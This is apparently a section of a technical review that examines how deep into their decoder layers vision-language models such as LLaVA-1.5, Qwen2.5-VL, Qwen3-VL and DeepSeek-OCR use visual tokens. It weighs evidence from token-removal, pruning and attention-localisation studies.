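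LLaVA-1.5's training data included RefCOCO, so having some localization examples was evidently not enough to produce a late horizon. Qwen2.5-VL's much larger and more varied localization data might have produced one. But the two models also differ in how precisely they can locate an object, so it is hard to attribute the result to the data alone.

Individual horizons may be imprecise. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, Fu and colleagues report a horizon at layer 31 of 32 with the 1% tolerance. The model scores only about 22, so 1% of its score is roughly 0.2 points, and changes in a few answers could move the horizon by several layers.

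### Whether stronger models look deeper

Wu and colleagues attribute the deeper horizon to better visual ability, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of the training recipe, because LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B differ in design as well as in data and encoder training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a Qwen2.5 decoder instead of Vicuna and can use thousands of visual tokens for a large image, while LLaVA-1.5-7B always uses 576. Either difference could move the horizon without a change in training.

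Within a single model family, too, ability does not predict how late a model uses visual tokens. *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2025) removed visual tokens from the last few layers of several models. On TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B normally scores 77.8 and the 7B version scores 82.8. Removing the tokens from the last four of the 3B model's 36 layers lowered its score to 59.3, while removing them from the last four of the 7B model's 28 layers lowered its score only to 74.1. The weaker model depended more on visual tokens in its last four layers, even though those layers make up a smaller share of its depth.

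Another difficulty is that a model that reads text in images badly loses little accuracy when its visual tokens are removed. *PlaM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, a multiple-choice test about charts, maps and web pages. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 35.4 when its text could not attend to the image at any layer and 41.1 with full access. Because the difference is less than six points, small fluctuations can change where the curve seems to level off. The corresponding scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were 44.6 and 70.3, a large enough difference for the curve to be meaningful.

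This objection is weaker on TextVQA. Shi and colleagues measured 47.2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B normally, 44.8 without visual tokens in the last eight of its 32 layers, and 18.1 without them in the last 16. The score therefore had room to fall much further than it did in the eight-layer test, and more than half of it was lost once the tokens were also removed from layers 17 to 24. Removing them from the last eight of 28 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B cut its score from 82.8 to 15.3. At a fairly similar relative depth, LLaVA-1.5-7B thus lost 5% of its score and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 82%, a difference too large for a low starting score alone to explain.

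The difference between the models could still partly reflect which questions each one answers correctly. Because LLaVA-1.5-7B uses a small, fixed image size, it may mostly get the questions about large, clear words right, and these may need less processing than the fine print that Qwen2.5-VL-7B can also read. Averages over a whole benchmark cannot rule this out. A fairer test would compare the models only on questions that both answer correctly with all their visual tokens.

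The prompt may also affect the results. Unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 47.2 on TextVQA in one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, but 58.3 in Wu and colleagues' comparison of pruning methods. The likely reason is that LLaVA's own evaluation prompt lists words that a separate OCR program has read from the image. With those words in the prompt, the model can answer some questions without using its visual tokens, so removing the tokens looks less harmful than it is.

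### Five models at every layer

Wang and colleagues measured depth profiles for five models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and both smaller Qwen2.5-VL models. For every possible layer $k$, they prevented all other tokens from attending to the visual tokens from that layer onward. They describe a common three-stage pattern in which the benefit from the image is small in the early layers, rises rapidly in the middle layers and plateaus in the late layers.

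Their raw scores also allow a more exact comparison. The table applies Fu and colleagues' 1% tolerance to them. Each entry gives the number of layers that need access to visual tokens for the model to come within 1% of its normal score, followed by that number as a fraction of total depth.

| Model | POPE | MMBench (English) | SEED-Bench-2-Plus | GQA | Normal GQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
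| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15 of 32 (0.47) | 12 of 32 (0.38) | 10 of 32 (0.31), unreliable | 23 of 32 (0.72) | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24 of 36 (0.67) | 24 of 36 (0.67) | 23 of 36 (0.64) | 33 of 36 (0.92) | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 of 28 (0.71) | 17 of 28 (0.61) | 18 of 28 (0.64) | 26 of 28 (0.93) | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 19 of 36 (0.53) | 23 of 36 (0.64) | 20 of 36 (0.56) | 33 of 36 (0.92) | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19 of 36 (0.53) | 22 of 36 (0.61) | 22 of 36 (0.61) | 32 of 36 (0.89) | 61.5 |

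GQA is the most useful column because the five models score almost the same on it. LLaVA-1.5-7B needs its visual tokens for 0.72 of its depth, while the four Qwen models need theirs for 0.89 to 0.93, so something other than the level of performance must explain the difference.

The training data are one possible explanation. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on GQA questions, and a model trained on fewer of them might reach its one-word answer in a later layer. That would be an effect of the recipe, but it would reflect familiarity with the test rather than a general tendency to ignore late visual tokens. The decoder is another possible explanation, since LLaVA-1.5-7B is the only one of the five models without a Qwen decoder.

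LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA profile seems reliable, because its scores with visual tokens blocked from layers 20 and 26 of 32 are within 0.1 points of those in Fan and colleagues' removal test.

The POPE column is further evidence against a simple link between a model's ability and how deep into its layers it needs visual tokens. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 88.8 against 87.5, but needs visual tokens for only 0.53 of its depth, compared with 0.71.

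The answer format may explain part of what looks like a difference in visual difficulty. SEED-Bench-2-Plus is full of text, yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B needs its visual tokens for only 18 of 28 layers on it, compared with the 27 that Wu and colleagues found on TextVQA and OCRBench. SEED-Bench-2-Plus supplies the possible answers, whereas the other two usually require the model to write out the words it has read. GQA also requires the model to produce a word, and all five models need their visual tokens into later layers on GQA than on any of the tests that ask for a yes, a no or a letter. The questions differ in other ways too, so whether answer format causes the difference still needs testing.

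Two groups report conflicting MME results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With visual tokens available in only the first 10 of the model's 28 layers, Wang and colleagues report 1,686 on the perception part of MME, almost the normal score of 1,690. Shi and colleagues report 1,112 in the equivalent condition, against a normal score of 1,696. The two groups' POPE scores with the first 16 layers available are much closer, at 82.5 and 79.5. Differences in how they implemented the test or ran the benchmark could explain the conflict, and horizons for this model on MME are doubtful until someone resolves it.

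In a second experiment based on the plateau, Wang and colleagues blended each model's late-layer attention weights with those of the language model it was built from. Scores rose slightly, for instance from 33.8 to 35.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar, a multiple-choice test whose questions are designed to require the image. They infer that visual training had damaged the late layers' language ability. But they searched for the best blend and starting layer separately for each model and benchmark, which tends to produce small gains by chance.

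In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blending across all layers lowered the MMBench score from 64.0 to 56.1, while blending only in the late layers did no harm. This fits the idea that the model's late layers function much as they did before visual training. However, the Qwen models tolerated blending at every depth, so the experiment doesn't show that late layers generally tolerate it better than earlier ones.

### Captions, short answers and older visual states

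Most of the tests so far require only a word or a letter as an answer. Ghosh and colleagues varied the type of output while using the same images from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. They tested models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families. For each image, a model had to give the letter of an option, the letter with the full text of the answer, or a caption. After a chosen layer, they dropped the visual tokens and passed only the text states through the rest of the decoder.

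Accuracy on letters fell gradually as the cut moved earlier. Requiring the answer's text as well made the model much more sensitive to early cuts, although the image was the same. Early cuts badly degraded captions, which came close to normal only when the visual tokens remained until the later layers. The scoring explains part of this ordering, because a longer answer has more chances to fail an exact match. Captions were scored more leniently, by how close the altered caption was in meaning to the model's original one, so strict scoring does not explain their sensitivity.

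Among the model families, LLaVA's captions recovered most strongly and InternVL's most weakly as the visual tokens were removed at deeper layers. The test compares each model with its own normal output, so it can show a loss even in a weak model, whose benchmark score might have little room to fall. The order agrees with the recipe hypothesis, since InternVL3's training included the encoder and used far more data. But InternVL also has a different decoder and splits images into more tokens, and its captions may be more specific, which would make them harder to reproduce.

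In their substitution experiment, Ghosh and colleagues combined the current text states at layer $l_b$ with outdated image states, saved from an earlier layer $l_a$:

$$Z_{\text{hybrid}} = \left(Z_{l_a}^{\text{img}},\; Z_{l_b}^{\text{txt}}\right), \qquad l_a < l_b$$

The remaining layers then ran on this mixture. For captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, similarity to the original stayed near 1.0 regardless of the gap between the two layers. When the researchers used outdated text states instead, similarity fell steadily as the gap grew, so the measure could detect damage. They found the same contrast in question answering, and with LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B.

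Together with the removal results, this suggests that captioning requires visual tokens to be available through much of the decoder but not to be updated there. However, the substitution test is informative only at layers where the text tokens still take information from the visual tokens. If $l_b$ lies beyond that point, any visual states would work equally well, including random ones. The three families behave alike despite their different recipes, so the recipe probably has little influence on whether visual tokens need updating, though it may still influence how long they need to be available.

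All these tests used models trained with visual tokens in every layer. Ghosh and colleagues also retrained truncated models, which recovered much of the lost captioning performance. So a drop in performance when late visual tokens are removed does not prove that a task inherently requires them.

### Removal during reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps might make a model less sensitive to losing visual tokens in late layers, if each step then needs fewer layers. It might also make the model more sensitive, because each step depends on the previous ones. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on M3CoT, a set of problems that require several steps of reasoning. The models either answered directly or first wrote a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning.

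When the researchers removed visual tokens at an early layer, direct answers matched the original model's more often than answers that followed written reasoning did. Captions deteriorated most and summaries least. Extra steps did not compensate for the layers that lacked visual tokens.

In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tested newer models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 families. They asked each model to describe its thinking briefly and then answer. In one experiment, they let the model write a certain number of tokens before deleting the visual tokens from all layers at once. Deleting them after 50 tokens lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the mathematics benchmark WeMath from 72.3 to 64.6, but deleting them after 200 tokens lowered it only to 71.7.

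They conclude that the models depend on the image mainly at the start of their reasoning. The scores for late deletion make this pattern look stronger than it is, because many answers were already complete by then. On HallusionBench, which tests for errors caused by visual illusions and misleading expectations, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote 109 tokens on average, so deletion after 200 tokens rarely affected the answer. The loss was substantial when a model needed the image for longer. On the logic benchmark LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 51.6 normally, 27.9 with deletion after 50 tokens and still only 47.5 with deletion after 300.

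Their other experiment removed visual tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers throughout the answer. The results can be compared directly with those of Wang and colleagues, who tested some of the same models on MMStar, apparently with the usual request for only the letter of an option. In their test, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.8 without blocking, and 62.8, 62.4 and 61.7 with the last 5, 10 and 15 of its 36 layers blocked. With written reasoning, Sammani and Deligiannis found that the score fell from 68.0 to 67.5, 64.5 and 57.2. The 4B version, which also has 36 layers, showed the same contrast.

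With the same weights and benchmark, removing visual access from 15 late layers seems to do little harm when the model answers with just a letter, but to lower its score by almost 11 points when it reasons first. This is a serious problem for the view that an early horizon measured on short answers is a fixed property of a model. It doesn't show that any single step of reasoning needs deeper access to the image, because small effects can accumulate over a longer answer.

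The experiment also comes close to separating the effect of the training recipe from that of the language model. Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B all use the 36-layer Qwen3-8B as their decoder, but have different encoders and training data.

| Visual tokens removed from | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | Molmo2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layers, WeMath | 72.3 | 72.0 | 56.3 |
| Last 5 of 36, WeMath | 73.1 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
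| Last 10 of 36, WeMath | 70.5 | 69.8 | 51.6 |
| Last 15 of 36, WeMath | 52.1 | 59.6 | 46.4 |
| No layers, LogicVista | 50.9 | 46.2 | 41.3 |
| Last 5 of 36, LogicVista | 47.5 | 46.4 | 42.4 |
| Last 10 of 36, LogicVista | 40.0 | 41.7 | 31.9 |
| Last 15 of 36, LogicVista | 26.1 | 33.3 | 27.7 |

In all three models, removing visual tokens from the last five layers lowers scores only slightly, apart from a drop of about three points for Qwen3-VL-8B on LogicVista, while removing them from the last 15 lowers scores substantially. Between these two settings, the order of the models is not consistent. When the tokens are removed from the last 10 layers, Molmo2-8B loses the largest share of its score on both benchmarks, but Qwen3-VL-8B loses less than InternVL3.5-8B on WeMath and about twice as much on LogicVista.

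One would expect this similarity if the language model largely determined how late visual tokens remain useful. But all three recipes are richer than LLaVA-1.5's, and testing in steps of five layers could hide a moderate shift. The comparison also lacks a model with the same Qwen3-8B decoder but LLaVA-1.5's frozen encoder and small instruction set.

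## Models reading text in images

Transcribing a page is nearly the opposite of the tests on which LLaVA-1.5 does not need visual tokens in its late layers. A transcription can be a thousand words long, and most of the image matters to some part of it. If training determines how deep into its layers a decoder uses visual tokens, a model trained mainly to transcribe, such as DeepSeek-OCR (released in 2025), should use them in later layers than LLaVA-1.5 does.

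### How DeepSeek-OCR differs from LLaVA-1.5

Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, wanted to know how few visual tokens a decoder needs to reproduce a page of text. Their encoder has about 380 million parameters and three parts in series. A network based on SAM, an image segmentation model, first processes the page in small windows. A compressor then reduces the number of vectors sixteenfold, and a CLIP network relates the remaining vectors across the whole page. A 1024 by 1024 pixel image starts as 4,096 patches and reaches the decoder as 256 visual tokens. The model can also use 64, 100 or 400 tokens, depending on the image size.

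The decoder has 12 layers and 3 billion parameters, of which about 570 million are active for each token. About 70% of the training data involves reading text, charts, formulas or diagrams, including 30 million PDF pages in about 100 languages. General image tasks make up 20% and plain text 10%. Training does not include an instruction-tuning stage.

Wei and colleagues trained the encoder in two steps. They first trained all of it on transcription with a small, separate language model. They then attached the final decoder, froze the SAM part and the compressor, and continued training only the CLIP part and the decoder. They describe no separate loss on the visual tokens, so visual supervision is unlikely to explain a difference from LLaVA-1.5.

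On pages of 600 to 700 text tokens, the model reached 98.5% precision with 100 visual tokens. On pages of 1,200 to 1,300 text tokens, it reached 87.1% with 100 visual tokens and 59.1% with 64. Some of this precision comes from the decoder's knowledge of language. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) corrupted words and sentences so that context no longer helped to predict them, and accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Tests on ordinary documents may understate how much the model needs its visual tokens, because it can use context to guess some of the text it fails to read.

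### Pruning a quarter of the tokens

*RTPrune* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested existing pruning methods on DeepSeek-OCR with 256 visual tokens. The tests used a tenth of OmniDocBench, a benchmark of varied PDF pages whose overall score averages the results for text, tables and formulas. The unpruned model scored 84.86. Its score fell to 57.24 when a random quarter of the visual tokens was removed, and to 4.78 when FastV removed a quarter. FastV had done almost no harm to LLaVA-1.5, even when it discarded half of the tokens.

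The researchers then varied the depth. At each layer in turn, from 0 to 11, they removed the 25% of visual tokens that received the least attention there.

| Layer at which pruning takes place | Score with 256 tokens | Score with 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 84.9 | 82.5 |
| 0 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
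| 7 | 27.6 | 38.9 |
| 8 | 47.7 | 49.1 |
| 9 | 68.7 | 63.0 |
| 10 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| 11 | 77.3 | 79.1 |

Pruning a quarter of the tokens does serious damage in any of the first nine layers, and only the last three layers tolerate it reasonably well. This tolerance seems to come much later than in LLaVA-1.5, but the test does not locate an information horizon because it never removes all the tokens. The model might still need the other three quarters in layer 11, or it might need very few tokens by layer 8 but lose some of those few to pruning.

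DeepSeek-OCR can evidently do without many tokens from the first layer onward if the right ones remain. Random pruning scores 57.2, which beats attention-based pruning at every layer from 0 to 8. RTPrune, the researchers' own method, removes a quarter of the tokens before the decoder starts and scores 79.2 on the same sample, slightly more than attention-based pruning at the last layer. It keeps the tokens with the largest norms (vector lengths) and merges the others into them. Merging contributes only a little, raising the score on the full benchmark from 76.4 to 77.4.

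FastV may choose poorly partly because attention to the prompt is a bad guide to which tokens the model will use later. A transcription prompt is the same for every page and doesn't single out any region. However, an uninformative ranking should do about as well as a random one, and FastV does far worse. Either the tokens that hold text systematically receive low attention, or deleting tokens inside the decoder is itself harmful.

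The last row of the table gives some support to the second possibility. With 256 tokens, Wan and colleagues list the same amount of computation for pruning at layer 11 as for the unpruned model. This suggests that they removed the tokens only after the last layer had processed them, too late to affect the first pass over the page. The score still fell by 7.6 points, perhaps because of a side effect such as shifted token positions while the model wrote its answer. The same side effect could have lowered the scores in the other rows.

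Scores near zero probably also reflect errors that disrupt the rest of a transcription. Wan and colleagues describe omissions, repetition and nonsense in the pruned models' transcriptions. Once a model starts repeating a line, it fails to transcribe the rest of the page, including words whose visual tokens are still available.

### The "reading twice" pattern

Wan and colleagues explain the result by a pattern they call reading twice. They took the visual tokens with the largest norms at the encoder's output and checked how many were also among the most attended tokens in each decoder layer. The overlap rose over the early layers and then fell. For the top three eighths of tokens on each measure, it peaked at 64.4%, compared with 37.5% expected by chance. They suggest that the shallow layers attend mainly to high-norm tokens, which carry the most salient text and structure, and that the deeper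 layers draw further detail from the remaining tokens. If so, pruning early by attention would discard tokens that the deeper layers would use.

They also report that 88.7% of the high-norm tokens were among the most attended in at least one layer. This number is less informative than it seems, because the running total can only grow as more layers are added. If each of the 12 layers had picked three eighths of the tokens independently at random, the total would have reached

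$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{8}\right)^{12} \approx 99.6\%$$

The drop in overlap in the deeper layers is better evidence of a second reading. But the researchers measured attention during the first pass, before the model had written anything, so the pattern may not show how the model reads while transcribing.

### Separating the possible causes

DeepSeek-OCR differs from LLaVA-1.5 in its training on text, its retrained encoder, its compression of visual tokens, the task it was tested on and the length of its answers. Any of these differences could make pruning more harmful.

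Compression is the easiest to isolate, because the same weights can run with different numbers of tokens. When RTPrune removed a quarter of the tokens, the model lost 31% of its score starting from 64 tokens, 26% from 100, 9% from 256 and 2% from 400, so compression makes removing tokens more harmful. The smaller settings also shrink the page, which blurs the text. But the depth pattern in the table is nearly the same with 256 tokens as with 400, and models with far more tokens can also lose most of their score. LightOnOCR, another transcription model, uses about 2,100 tokens per page. Its score fell from 84.9 to 5.9 when FitPrune, which also prunes by attention inside the decoder, reduced the average to about 1,240.

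The collapse also occurs without specialised training. In *FastOCR*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied FastV to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-3B and to dots.ocr, a model trained for document transcription. Removing roughly 70% of the visual tokens after the second layer reduced Qwen2.5-VL's score on OmniDocBench from 72.8 to 10.7 and dots.ocr's from 85.5 to 19.4. The general model lost a larger share of its score. LLaVA-1.5 had lost little on short questions and captions after a cut of similar size. The task and the length of the output probably explain much of this contrast, although Qwen2.5-VL's pretraining included many documents.

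Tang and colleagues' method shows why long transcription is sensitive to permanent deletion. It keeps every visual token in memory, lets a few layers attend to all of them at each step, and restricts the other layers to the 5% that these few attend to most. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL retained 98% of its score. The model needs only a small part of the page at any moment, but that part changes as the transcription proceeds, so a token deleted as useless for the first line may be essential for the tenth.

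The layers with the most attention to the image were in the middle and late parts of both decoders. For every document, they included layers 17, 19, 21, 31 and 33 in Qwen2.5-VL (Tang and colleagues count 34 layers, though the 3B model has 36) and layers 16, 20 and 27 (the last of 28) in dots.ocr. Transcription thus seems to go with late attention to the image in both a general and a specialist model.

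A more direct test of OCR training compares the same model before and after it. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B on 12,000 transcription examples using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They looked for "OCR heads", attention heads that attend most strongly to the part of the image showing the text the model is writing. In most of their tests, disabling the top 20 heads hurt performance far more than disabling random heads from the same layers, so the OCR heads contribute to the models' performance.

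Fine-tuning improved transcription but hardly changed which attention heads tracked the text or how deep they were in the model. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of content, 17 to 20 stayed the same. In Qwen2-VL, the average depth of the heads, weighted by how well they tracked the text, went from layer 18.70 to 18.68 of 28 for running text and from 17.23 to 17.57 for formulas. The text error rate on held-out pages fell from 0.080 to 0.013.

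This is evidence against the idea that any OCR training moves reading into later layers. It is weaker evidence about DeepSeek-OCR, whose developers used tens of millions of pages and trained the decoder's weights directly. Both Qwen models could also read documents before the fine-tuning, so if training produced the late profile, it may have done so before then.

Huangfu and colleagues also found that 13 to 17 of the top 20 OCR heads were among the top 20 heads for copying a passage from a long text with no image. This supports the view that the decoder inherits part of its depth profile from language training. But they identified the copying heads in the finished vision-language models, so visual training may have shaped those heads too.

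*Hawkeye* (2026) similarly reports that attention in the last four layers of Qwen3-VL changed little after fine-tuning on illegible text. For words that a separate OCR program could also find, attention in the 4B model peaked on the word being written 41% of the time before fine-tuning and 37% after. In the 8B model, the shares were 34% and 33%. Chance was about 2%, so attention in these layers already followed the text before fine-tuning.

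The retrained encoder is the least tested cause. Wan and colleagues suggest that retraining weakens the match between visual features and language, which would make pruning methods designed for frozen encoders unreliable. But they did not compare DeepSeek-OCR with a version whose encoder stayed frozen.

### Whether the task alone is enough

If reading text requires late layers whatever the training recipe, models should use visual tokens in those layers even when the answer is short. In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered passages as images and asked Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph questions about them. For each layer, they measured how much attention the last input token gave to the patches containing the evidence for the answer, relative to the average image patch. In roughly the first half of the layers, the evidence patches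 received no more attention than average. Their relative attention then rose sharply and stayed high through the last layer in all four models.

Late layers can therefore attend to text in an image even when the model's output is short. It is less certain that they use what they attend to, because the pattern was almost the same when the models answered incorrectly. The measure is also relative, so the evidence can receive several times the average attention for a late layer even if that layer gives the image very little attention in total.

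Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models find the evidence but often fail to use it. As support, they report that enlarging the evidence on the page by half corrected 21.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and made 5.5% wrong. But larger letters also give the encoder a clearer image, so some of the original errors may have come from text too small to recognise.

Glyph is GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking after further training on rendered text, so the two models are a nearly matched pair. Zeng and colleagues scored how well attention ranked the evidence patches above the others, with 1 as a perfect ranking. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the score rose with the extra training from 0.468 to 0.555 for the later half of the layers and from 0.455 to 0.497 for the earlier half. The later half's advantage grew on all four datasets, but by only 0.007 to 0.030 on the other three, and each score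 is based on 100 questions. The later half already had an advantage before the extra training, and the small increase is in the direction the recipe hypothesis predicts.

In a causal experiment, the layer most sensitive to the removal of text information varied by model and benchmark. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) compared a model's internal states for photographs with and without their text, found the main directions in which the states differed, and removed those directions at one layer at a time. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the most sensitive layer was 18 of 36 on questions about text in everyday scenes, 30 on the mixed benchmark OCRBench and 4 on infographics. For InternVL3.5-4B, it was layer 2 on both scene text and OCRBench, and layer 17 on infographics. The paper attributes the difference between models mainly to design, because Qwen3-VL feeds image features into several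 decoder layers and InternVL3.5 only into the first.

So reading text does not by itself make one late layer decisive. But the experiment altered text tokens as well as visual ones, and damage at layer 2 can destroy information that the model would have used much later. The result is compatible with the removal tests, where text-reading questions had late horizons even in LLaVA-1.5, so the task alone seems to move the horizon somewhat later.

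None of these studies separates the effect of the task from the effect of the training recipe in DeepSeek-OCR. The effect of the task could be tested without further training by removing all visual tokens from each layer onward, using the same weights and pages, once for full transcription and once for a one-word answer. Isolating the effect of the recipe would require training four models from the same encoder and decoder, with the same number of visual tokens. Two would train on transcription and two on general short-answer data, with the encoder frozen in one model of each pair and trained in the other. Running the same removal test on all four would show whether the OCR data, the retrained encoder or only their combination changes how late in the decoder visual tokens are still used.

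## Comparing attention and probes across model families

Attention measurements and probes don't disturb the model as removal tests do, because researchers record its internal states while it runs normally. If a richer recipe makes a model use its visual tokens in later layers, these measurements should differ between LLaVA-1.5 and newer families. They do differ, but the most directly relevant study attributes the difference to the language model.

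### Which layers pick out the relevant part of an image

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used questions about photographs and documents for which annotators had drawn a box around the evidence. For each decoder layer, they recorded how much attention the last input token gave to each image patch, averaged over the attention heads. They then scored the layer with a measure called AUROC:

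$$\mathrm{AUROC}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|P^+|\,|P^-|} \sum_{i \in P^+} \sum_{j \in P^-} \mathbb{1}\left[a_i^{(\ell)} > a_j^{(\ell)}\right]$$

Here $P^+$ is the set of patches that overlap the box, $P^-$ is the set of all other patches, and $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is the attention to patch $i$ at layer $\ell$. Each evidence patch in $P^+$ is paired with each patch in $P^-$, and the score is the share of pairs in which the evidence patch receives more attention. With 10 evidence patches out of 576, there are 5,660 pairs, and a score of 0.92 means that the evidence patch receives more attention in about 5,200 of them. Random attention would score 0.5.

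The researchers used 100 TextVQA examples to select the 10% of each model's layers with the highest average scores. The table also gives the average position of those layers as a fraction of decoder depth.

| Model | Best layers | Average position | AUROC of best layers | Average AUROC of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14, 15, 17, 19 of 32 | 0.51 | 0.921 | 0.840 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13 to 16 of 40 | 0.36 | 0.922 | 0.860 |
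| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18, 22, 24 of 28 | 0.76 | 0.891 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49 to 53, 55, 56 of 64 | 0.82 | 0.882 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17, 19, 21, 23 of 34 | 0.59 | 0.803 | 0.654 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35, 37, 40, 41, 47, 53, 58 of 62 | 0.72 | 0.847 | 0.690 |

The best layers are near the middle of LLaVA-1.5-7B and nearer the output in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They differ by 0.25 in relative depth, about as much as the two models' information horizons do. In both models, the best layers also come shortly before the horizon for text-reading questions.

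Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that either design or training could cause the differences between families, and they leave the question open. The best layers can also differ between models trained with the same recipe. LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B share their data and training procedure, yet the best layers of the 13B model are 0.15 earlier in relative depth, which is more than half of the gap between LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

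In Gemma 3, some layers that locate the evidence well are six layers apart. These include four of the seven best layers in the 27B version (35, 41, 47 and 53) and layers 17 and 23 in the 4B version. This spacing suggests a repeating element in the network's design, because training data seems unlikely to produce a six-layer period.

AUROC is relative, like Zeng and colleagues' measure, so a layer can score well while giving the image very little total attention, as the later layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B do.

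A high score also does not mean that the model's answers depend on the layer's access to the image. For comparison, the researchers scored an existing method that uses only the final layer's attention. With some smoothing, it reached 0.82 on TextVQA in what appears to be LLaVA-1.5-7B. But Shi and colleagues had found that removing visual tokens from the last eight of this model's 32 layers barely affected its TextVQA performance. The final layer's attention can evidently locate the right words in the image even when the answer hardly depends on that layer's access to them.

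The paper's title refers to a similar gap, in which deeper layers attended more to the evidence than to other patches even when the model answered incorrectly. When the researchers darkened everything except the regions that the best layers attended to and asked the question again, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's exact-match score rose from 73.4 to 78.4, so attention had marked a useful region. But the altered image passed through the whole model again, with a prompt that pointed to the highlighted area, so the gain does not show which layers use the evidence.

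### Early, late and scattered peaks in Qwen3-VL

The same measure gives very different results for newer Qwen models. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) applied it to three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the score peaked at about 0.75 to 0.77 in layers 0 to 5, counting from zero, and was low in later layers. The 8B version has 36 layers. In GLM-4.6V-Flash, the score peaked in layers 15 to 20 of 40.

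Raghu and Pandev connect this contrast to how the models receive visual features. The Qwen3-VL models use DeepStack, which injects visual features from several levels into the decoder's layers. GLM-4.6V-Flash receives visual features only as input tokens, as LLaVA does. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test a Qwen3-VL model without DeepStack, and the two families also differ in their language models and training.

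The GLM result fits the recipe hypothesis poorly. GLM-4.6V-Flash is much newer than LLaVA-1.5, and its training included reinforcement learning on reasoning. Yet its best layers are at relative depths of 0.38 to 0.50, no later than those of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A modern recipe evidently does not always move this kind of attention to later layers.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ConFoThinking*, found later peaks in Qwen3-VL-8B, and found that they varied from one image to the next. They divided the average attention to the target region $R$ by the average attention to the whole image $I$:

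$$s^{(\ell)}(R) = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} \bar a_p^{(\ell)}}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{p \in I} \bar a_p^{(\ell)}}$$

Here $\bar a_p^{(\ell)}$ is the attention to patch $p$, averaged over heads and over a set of text tokens. The layer with the highest ratio varied by image. The most common was layer 22 of 36, but it had the highest ratio in only 19.3% of images. Layer 22 was also the most common in Qwen3-VL-4B, which also has 36 layers, at 18.2%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most common was layer 20 of 28, at 25.9%.

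Both groups took their images from the same annotated collection, Visual-CoT, so a difference in image collection does not explain the conflict over Qwen3-VL. Averaging over images does not explain it either, because layer 22 also had the highest average ratio in Qwen3-VL-8B.

The choice of measure could explain much more. Suppose an image has 100 patches, 10 of which contain the evidence. One layer gives each evidence patch a weight of 1.1 and every other patch a weight of 1. Its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but its ratio is only about 1.1. Another layer gives one evidence patch a weight of 30, the other nine a weight of 0.9 and the remaining patches a weight of 1. Its AUROC is 0.1, far below chance, but its ratio is about 3.0. If early layers gave the whole evidence region slightly more weight and later layers gave a small part of it much more, AUROC would peak early and the ratio would peak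 late.

The text from which attention is measured also matters. Wu, Xue and colleagues compared attention from the question with attention from a short description, written by GPT-5, of what to look for. In most layers, attention from the description was more concentrated on the target. The models may differ as well, since Raghu and Pandev tested the Thinking versions. Running both measures on one model with the same text tokens would remove much of this uncertainty. Until then, the early peaks only weakly support the idea that DeepStack determines where a model attends to evidence. Zeng and colleagues also found that Qwen3-VL-8B favoured the evidence only in the later half of its layers, which weakens that support further.

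Attention in the late layers may sometimes follow an answer the model has already chosen. Wu, Xue and colleagues studied cases where Qwen3-VL-8B gave the wrong coordinates for an object and then answered incorrectly. Attention focused more on the true region in the middle layers, then shifted in the late layers toward the wrong region the model was naming. An attention profile of the late layers would show heavy use of the image, even though the model seems to have located the object correctly much earlier.

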